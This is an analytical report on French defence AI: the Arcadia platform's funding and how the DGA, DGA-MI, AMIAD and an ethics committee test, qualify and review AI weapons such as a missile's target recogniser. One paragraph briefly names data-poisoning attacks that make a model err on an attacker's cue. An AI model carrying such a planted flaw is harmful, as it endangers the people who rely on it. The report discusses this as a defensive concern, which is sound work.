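For now France is paying for Arcadia itself. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) describes it as a platform for the general staff and a programme worth several billion euros. Much of that money has not yet been awarded. Thales built its own candidate system in five months and plans to bid for every layer of Arcadia, against competitors that include Systematic and ChapsVision. According to Thierry's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026), Mistral AI, one of the companies already developing Arcadia, also works with the ministry on drafting armament contracts and planning naval missions. It is unclear which budget programme will fund Arcadia, or how much of the money will pass through the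 DGA.

France also sought European money but was refused. On 3 July 2026 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) set out the first European Defence Projects of Common Interest, a label for large joint projects under the EU's defence industry programme. The Commission chose five areas: drones, maritime and seabed defence, space, air and missile defence, and the security of the EU's eastern flank. Command and control was not among them. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentioned the refusal on 7 September.

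The reason became clearer in October. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reports that the successful projects each brought together around ten companies from several countries, while Arcadia was judged too French for the time being. The financial loss is probably modest. The Commission had set aside €325 million for all five projects, according to its announcement on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. An equal share would be €65 million, a small sum for a programme costing billions. European backing would have mattered more to France as a way to bring in other countries.

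Germany is the obvious partner, but its officials have doubts. President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration in July on a sovereign European digital backbone for defence, with Arcadia as the starting point (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). Internal German notes obtained by Politico show officials worrying that they would exchange dependence on an American company for dependence on a French one. They did not want Arcadia to interfere with a German platform, though they accepted that the two would have to share information. France could answer the objection in Brussels by giving foreign companies a real share of the work, but that would leave less for the French firms now competing for it.

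## Who tests and qualifies AI systems

The DGA decides whether the weapons it buys meet the requirements, including those that contain AI. Since 2024 AMIAD has also had a formal role in judging AI, and the published rules don't specify what happens if the two disagree about a system.

### Five separate judgements

A military AI system may have to pass several checks before anyone uses it, and passing one doesn't mean passing the others.

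| Judgement | Question | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How well does the system perform on defined tests? | Whoever runs the tests: the developer, DGA-MI, AMIAD or an outside laboratory | Test data and measured results |
| Qualification | Does the system meet its specified requirements? | The DGA's operations directorate | Trials, simulations and a safety file |
| Certification | Does a product or a way of working meet a set standard? | AMIAD for defence AI products, civil bodies for commercial ones | An assessment against the standard |
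| Security accreditation | Are the security risks acceptable for use? | The accreditation authority for the system | Risk analysis and security audits |
| Legal review | Would international law prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances? | The state, through the defence ministry | Design, intended use and expected effects |

An evaluation measures how well a system performs. It might show that a recogniser finds 94 of the 100 tanks in a set of images, but someone other than the evaluator has to decide whether 94 is enough.

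For equipment that the DGA buys, that decision is qualification. The basic text on armament operations is the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction N° 1618/ARM/CAB sur le déroulement des opérations d'armement* (2019). The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Circulaire N° 2024/118/ARM/DGA/D relative à l'exercice de l'autorité technique* (2025) explains the role of safety in the process. The project team in the operations directorate compiles a file showing that the equipment is safe, then pronounces the qualification. It can ask the DGA's technical service for an opinion on the risks to people and property. The engineers who write these opinions work independently of the project teams and can recommend limits on use or prohibit some uses. A team that doesn't ask for an opinion has to record that choice and take responsibility for safety itself.

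The circular has no special rules for AI, and the dangers it describes are those to the crew, the operators and friendly troops nearby. If an AI system mistook a civilian lorry for an enemy vehicle, the people in danger would be outside these groups, so a favourable safety opinion would provide little information about that risk.

Certification depends on a written standard, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national measurement and testing laboratory, offers a civil one for AI. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* covers how a company manages every stage of an AI system's life. LNE says certified companies undergo follow-up audits after one and two years and a renewal audit after three. Because the audits examine the company's processes, a certified start-up could still have a system that recognises tanks poorly.

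Security accreditation deals with risks such as leaks and intrusion, and AI adds new ones. An attacker might corrupt the training data so that the model later makes a mistake of the attacker's choosing, or recover sensitive data from the finished model. Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense* notes that the forces have had a cybersecurity doctrine for years, but asks what happens when attackers target the model or its training data.

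AID and the military cyber command ran a competition on AI security and awarded the prizes on 30 April 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge* reports that PRISM Eval analyses how the behaviour of AI systems drifts, while the research institute CEA-List protects image classifiers against maliciously altered data. Experts from the DGA and AMIAD attended the ceremony, but it is unclear whether either body now uses these tools.

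Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.

### DGA-MI's test benches and AI specialists

DGA-MI works on almost all armament operations. According to the DGA's 2021 description of the centre, it has ranges for measuring how visible an object is to radar, and benches for evaluating radars, missile seekers, optical sensors and electronic warfare equipment. Other facilities test whether an information system does its job and is easy to use.

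The centre also uses digital and hybrid simulation. A digital simulation runs entirely in software. A hybrid simulation normally connects real equipment to an artificial scene. Engineers can, for example, show a real missile seeker a simulated target long before anyone fires the missile, and repeat the same approach in fog, with decoys or with a damaged sensor.

The centre had most of this equipment before the current wave of AI, but it suits AI testing well. A recogniser that works on clean photographs may fail on the noisy signal from a moving seeker, and DGA-MI can reproduce that signal. It has not made public how it tests learned systems, how many test cases it uses or what error rate it accepts.

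A recent job notice gives some idea of DGA-MI's current AI work. *Ingénieur expert en urbanisation de l'IA dans les programmes d'armements F/H*, a Civils de la Défense notice that closed on 19 October 2026, advertised for an engineer to help programme teams with AI from specification to qualification. The engineer would build proofs of concept where necessary and test them in representative simulated scenarios. According to the notice, many armament programmes want to use AI on battlefield data but need DGA-MI's support to do so.

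Civils de la Défense's *F/H Adjoint technique en charge du projet IA F/H* advertises the other post, in the sub-directorate for weapon systems, which covers missiles, radar, electronic warfare, optical sensors and navigation. The person hired would help its specialists use deep learning, generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). The work includes simulations and specifications for AI investments.

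DGA-MI therefore still has an AI role inside weapons programmes, two and a half years after AMIAD's creation. The notices are weaker evidence of how much expertise it has. Both posts are open to people with no more than five years' experience, and some of the work is helping the centre's own experts use AI rather than testing it.

DGA-MI cannot do every test. The DGA has separate centres for flight tests, missile firings and land equipment, and the engineers who write safety opinions can call on any test centre under the engineering directorate. A recognition system inside a missile would probably be tested on benches at Bruz for months before a few expensive firings elsewhere. How these other centres test AI is not public either.

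In its 2019 task force report, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense*, the ministry planned to rely on the LNE laboratory to design, develop and apply performance measures for AI and the accompanying test sets. LNE regards the evaluation of intelligent systems as a largely new measurement problem, because their value lies above all in their ability to adapt. It runs evaluation campaigns in which developers can compare their systems with competitors'. It is unclear which defence systems LNE has tested since 2019, or whether DGA-MI took part.

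The DGA had already used a similar approach in research competitions that it funded with ANR. In MALIN, launched in December 2017, six teams spent three years trying to locate people indoors without GPS, and the organisers measured their performance in increasingly difficult trials. DEFALS did the same for software that detects doctored images. These competitions can show which techniques work best, but a winning team's prototype would still have to go through qualification like any other system.

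### AMIAD's powers and the fifty experts

AMIAD's 2024 rules, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées, allow its technical teams to label defence AI products and, where appropriate, certify them. The same teams build AI services and advise armament operations. The rules don't define the label or the certificate, or name a standard that products must meet.

A unit for quality, certification and data checks whether AMIAD's own products conform to requirements. It also organises the method for assessing outside products, which the agency's AI engineers can examine. Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD audited outside tools for security and alignment, to find out exactly what was inside them. By alignment, he presumably meant whether a tool behaves as its users intend. He gave no details of the tests, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

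AMIAD and the DGA both issue technical authority opinions (*avis d'autorité technique*). AMIAD's concern AI, while the DGA's are safety opinions about physical risks to people and property. An AI-equipped weapon might need both. AMIAD's rules don't give its director an explicit power to block a qualification, so the effect of his opinion probably depends on the DGA's willingness to follow it or on the minister's support.

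Before 2024, much of the ministry's AI expertise was in the DGA, which had created a professional specialism for data science and AI by 2019. The task force estimated that the ministry would need about 80 AI specialists in 2020 and 200 in 2023, 130 of them at the DGA. The task force also wanted an AI architect or expert on the team of every armament operation with an AI component. Thierry Golder, head of the DGA's AI specialism, was due to speak on AI in armament programmes in May 2022 at an event listed by the aerospace industry cluster Aerospace Valley (2022).

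The number of AMIAD's first fifty or so experts who came from DGA-MI is not public. DGA-MI is an obvious source because AMIAD set up on its site, but AID's coordination cell and other services also had AI staff. If the ministry had reached its target of 200 specialists, fifty would have been a quarter of them, and most would have stayed where they were.

The public evidence also shows only roughly which skills stayed behind. DGA-MI still has its seeker, radar and electronic warfare test benches and the specialists who run them, and it is hiring people to bring AI into that work. AMIAD took on the central teams that build AI products. Testing a weapon's AI well requires both kinds of knowledge, since an error may come from the model, the sensor or their interaction.

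### A start-up's recogniser on a DGA weapon

Suppose a start-up has trained a model to recognise one type of armoured vehicle in infrared images, and the DGA wants to use it in a guided missile. The steps and figures here are illustrative, not DGA procedure.

The start-up brings AMIAD a recogniser that has performed well on the start-up's own images. AMIAD examines the recogniser, asks where the training data came from and looks for ways to fool it. AMIAD might then give the recogniser a label or write an opinion for the DGA, although nobody has yet tested it in the missile.

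The DGA's programme team now writes the requirement, with help from DGA-MI. The team has to state the vehicle type, distance, weather, angle of approach and acceptable number of errors, because "recognises armoured vehicles" is too vague to test. It also has to count missed targets separately from false alarms. DGA-MI runs the recogniser with the real seeker on a bench, and another centre later carries out the firings.

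If the recogniser completes 300 trials without an error, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). To support a ceiling of 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

A rate of 1% may be far too high, since it would mean about 50 false identifications if the missile's sensor examined 5,000 civilian vehicles over a campaign. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 images from one flight over one training ground mostly repeat the same test.

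The ceiling also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, which may not include snow. If the team divides its 300 trials equally among six kinds of weather and terrain, it has 50 for each, and 50 trials without an error support a higher ceiling, about 6%, for that condition alone.

Tests cannot cover every condition a system will meet, and this is a bigger problem for learned systems. Engineers who have tested a valve at 0°C and 40°C can usually predict from physics how it will behave at 20°C. They have much less reason to trust a neural network on an image that falls between two tested ones, because a change too small for a person to notice can alter its answer. In 2019 the task force acknowledged in Vie publique that existing safety methods for critical software did not suit neural networks, and that checking performance alone was not enough.

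The task force's answer was to set a "right level" of confidence for each function, based on how serious a failure would be. For a critical function, the DGA might rule out some techniques, require a person to confirm the result, or add a simpler program that limits what the neural network can do. For the missile, that program might reject any target outside the area the commander had chosen. The recogniser could still make mistakes inside that area, but its mistakes would matter in fewer places.

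Simulation can supply thousands more trials cheaply, but it helps only if the simulated images resemble those the seeker will capture in use. The team needs real trials to establish that.

The operations directorate then decides whether to qualify the missile, once the separate security and legal questions have been settled. If AMIAD advised against the recogniser but the missile met every requirement in the DGA's specification, the programme team could presumably delay the missile, restrict its use or proceed anyway.

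The problem returns when the start-up retrains the model. A new version may recognise snow-covered vehicles better but do worse on something it used to get right, and the 300 trials were run on the old version. Repeating the whole programme for each update would remove much of the benefit of using AI, so the DGA would need a smaller set of tests that it could repeat quickly, and would fully requalify the model only after larger changes.

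### The ethics committee and the legal review

The minister asked the defence ethics committee for an opinion on AI. The committee is advisory, and the minister appoints its 18 members, who include the DGA's own adviser on legal and ethical matters. Its opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, published on Vie publique, contains nine principles and twelve recommendations.

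The committee wants each system to be tested, verified and validated for defined uses, and in some cases certified. It wants these checks repeated as the system and its uses change. The requirements should match the expected benefits and the risks, so a translation app need not meet the same standard as a missile.

The committee proposes three criteria for reliability. Results should match the system's purpose and specification. The people concerned should be able to understand how and why the system reached a result, and its training and test data should be documented. The system should cope with unexpected inputs, enemy attacks and its own failures. The opinion sets no numerical thresholds, so it gives the DGA and AMIAD a sound list of things to test but little help in deciding when a system has passed.

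The committee's opinion matters partly because the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so developers cannot rely on the Act to determine what the French forces should accept.

According to the committee, AI is not in itself a weapon, so international law does not prohibit it as such, but some uses could be unlawful. The committee supports legal review throughout a system's life, particularly when AI helps to identify or classify targets or to open fire. France already provides for a new review during service if changes to a weapon's functions could invalidate the earlier conclusion. In the missile example, teaching the recogniser to find a new type of vehicle would very likely count as such a change. It is less clear whether routine retraining on better images would.

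Rondepierre takes a similar view. He told deputies that, in his personal opinion, AI did not call the legal review into question but changed the kind of evidence the ministry had to provide. For an artillery shell, reviewers can study accuracy and blast. For the recogniser, they would also need to know how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, what data it was trained on, and how it handles uncertain identifications.

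His distinction makes sense in law, since Article 36 applies the same test to any weapon. In practice, gathering the evidence may be the hardest part. If the DGA cannot establish how often a recognition system confuses a lorry with an armoured vehicle, the reviewers cannot properly judge whether it can distinguish civilian from military targets.

This matters most when jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. Rondepierre said a commander would then have to set the conditions for firing in advance. He also said the engineers who build these systems know their effects very precisely, which seems too confident for neural networks. The ministry's own task force had warned that image recognition could give completely wrong results, or fail when someone changed a few pixels. The technology has improved since 2019, but engineers still cannot fully predict how a large network will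 respond to an unfamiliar image.

### AMIAD as builder and certifier

AMIAD builds AI products, so it has a reason to find that they work, and its organisation does little to remove this conflict of interest. Its certification unit reports to the sub-director for project delivery, who is also responsible for meeting deadlines. The technical sub-director, who prepares the agency's formal opinions, also runs the departments of AI engineers that develop its products. Alain Droniou held the technical post when Thierry interviewed him in October 2026.

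A circular in the Bulletin officiel des armées requires the experts who give the DGA's safety opinions to act independently of the project teams, and requires their managers to protect that independence. AMIAD's 2024 rules contain no equivalent clause, although the agency may have unpublished internal safeguards.

The arrangement has practical reasons behind it. AI specialists are scarce, and people who build models tend to be good at finding their faults. The ministry also wanted to depend less on outside suppliers, which would be difficult if it had to hire one to check all its work. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that AMIAD developed its tools with the forces that would use them, and that he could provide evidence of how it had applied ethical principles to any given system. Working closely with users should reveal many faults, but it does not replace an independent test, because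 users may want a tool quickly and have little chance to notice rare errors.

The DGA still has to qualify any weapon it buys, which provides an outside check on the AI inside it. The conflict is more serious when AMIAD delivers a tool straight to the forces. The DGA's safety process applies automatically only to equipment the DGA acquires. For other purchases, the service responsible has to request it. The DGA also normally gives no safety opinion on an unmodified commercial product used as its manufacturer intended. AMIAD could request an opinion on its own tools, but the published rules don't require it to.

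One such tool might be DeMAIA, which AMIAD showed at the Eurosatory arms fair in 2024. It analyses images from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red box around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. The crew still decides what to do, but a missed enemy could lead to deaths. The ethics committee's description of DeMAIA gives its range but no rate of missed detections or false alarms.

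The task force also suggested in 2019 that a trusted outside provider might eventually certify some AI functions. LNE would be a natural candidate for methods and unclassified products. Classified weapons would need a provider with security clearance and access to military data, which DGA-MI already has. Giving DGA-MI the final check on AMIAD's most sensitive products would separate the developer from the evaluator without creating another agency. The DGA would have to take on extra work, and AMIAD would have to give up some control.

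No error rates from DGA-MI or AMIAD tests of a French military AI system appear to be public. The ministry has good reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness, for example by waiting for snow if a recognition system failed in it. The ministry could still publish how many products AMIAD has assessed and how many it has refused to certify.
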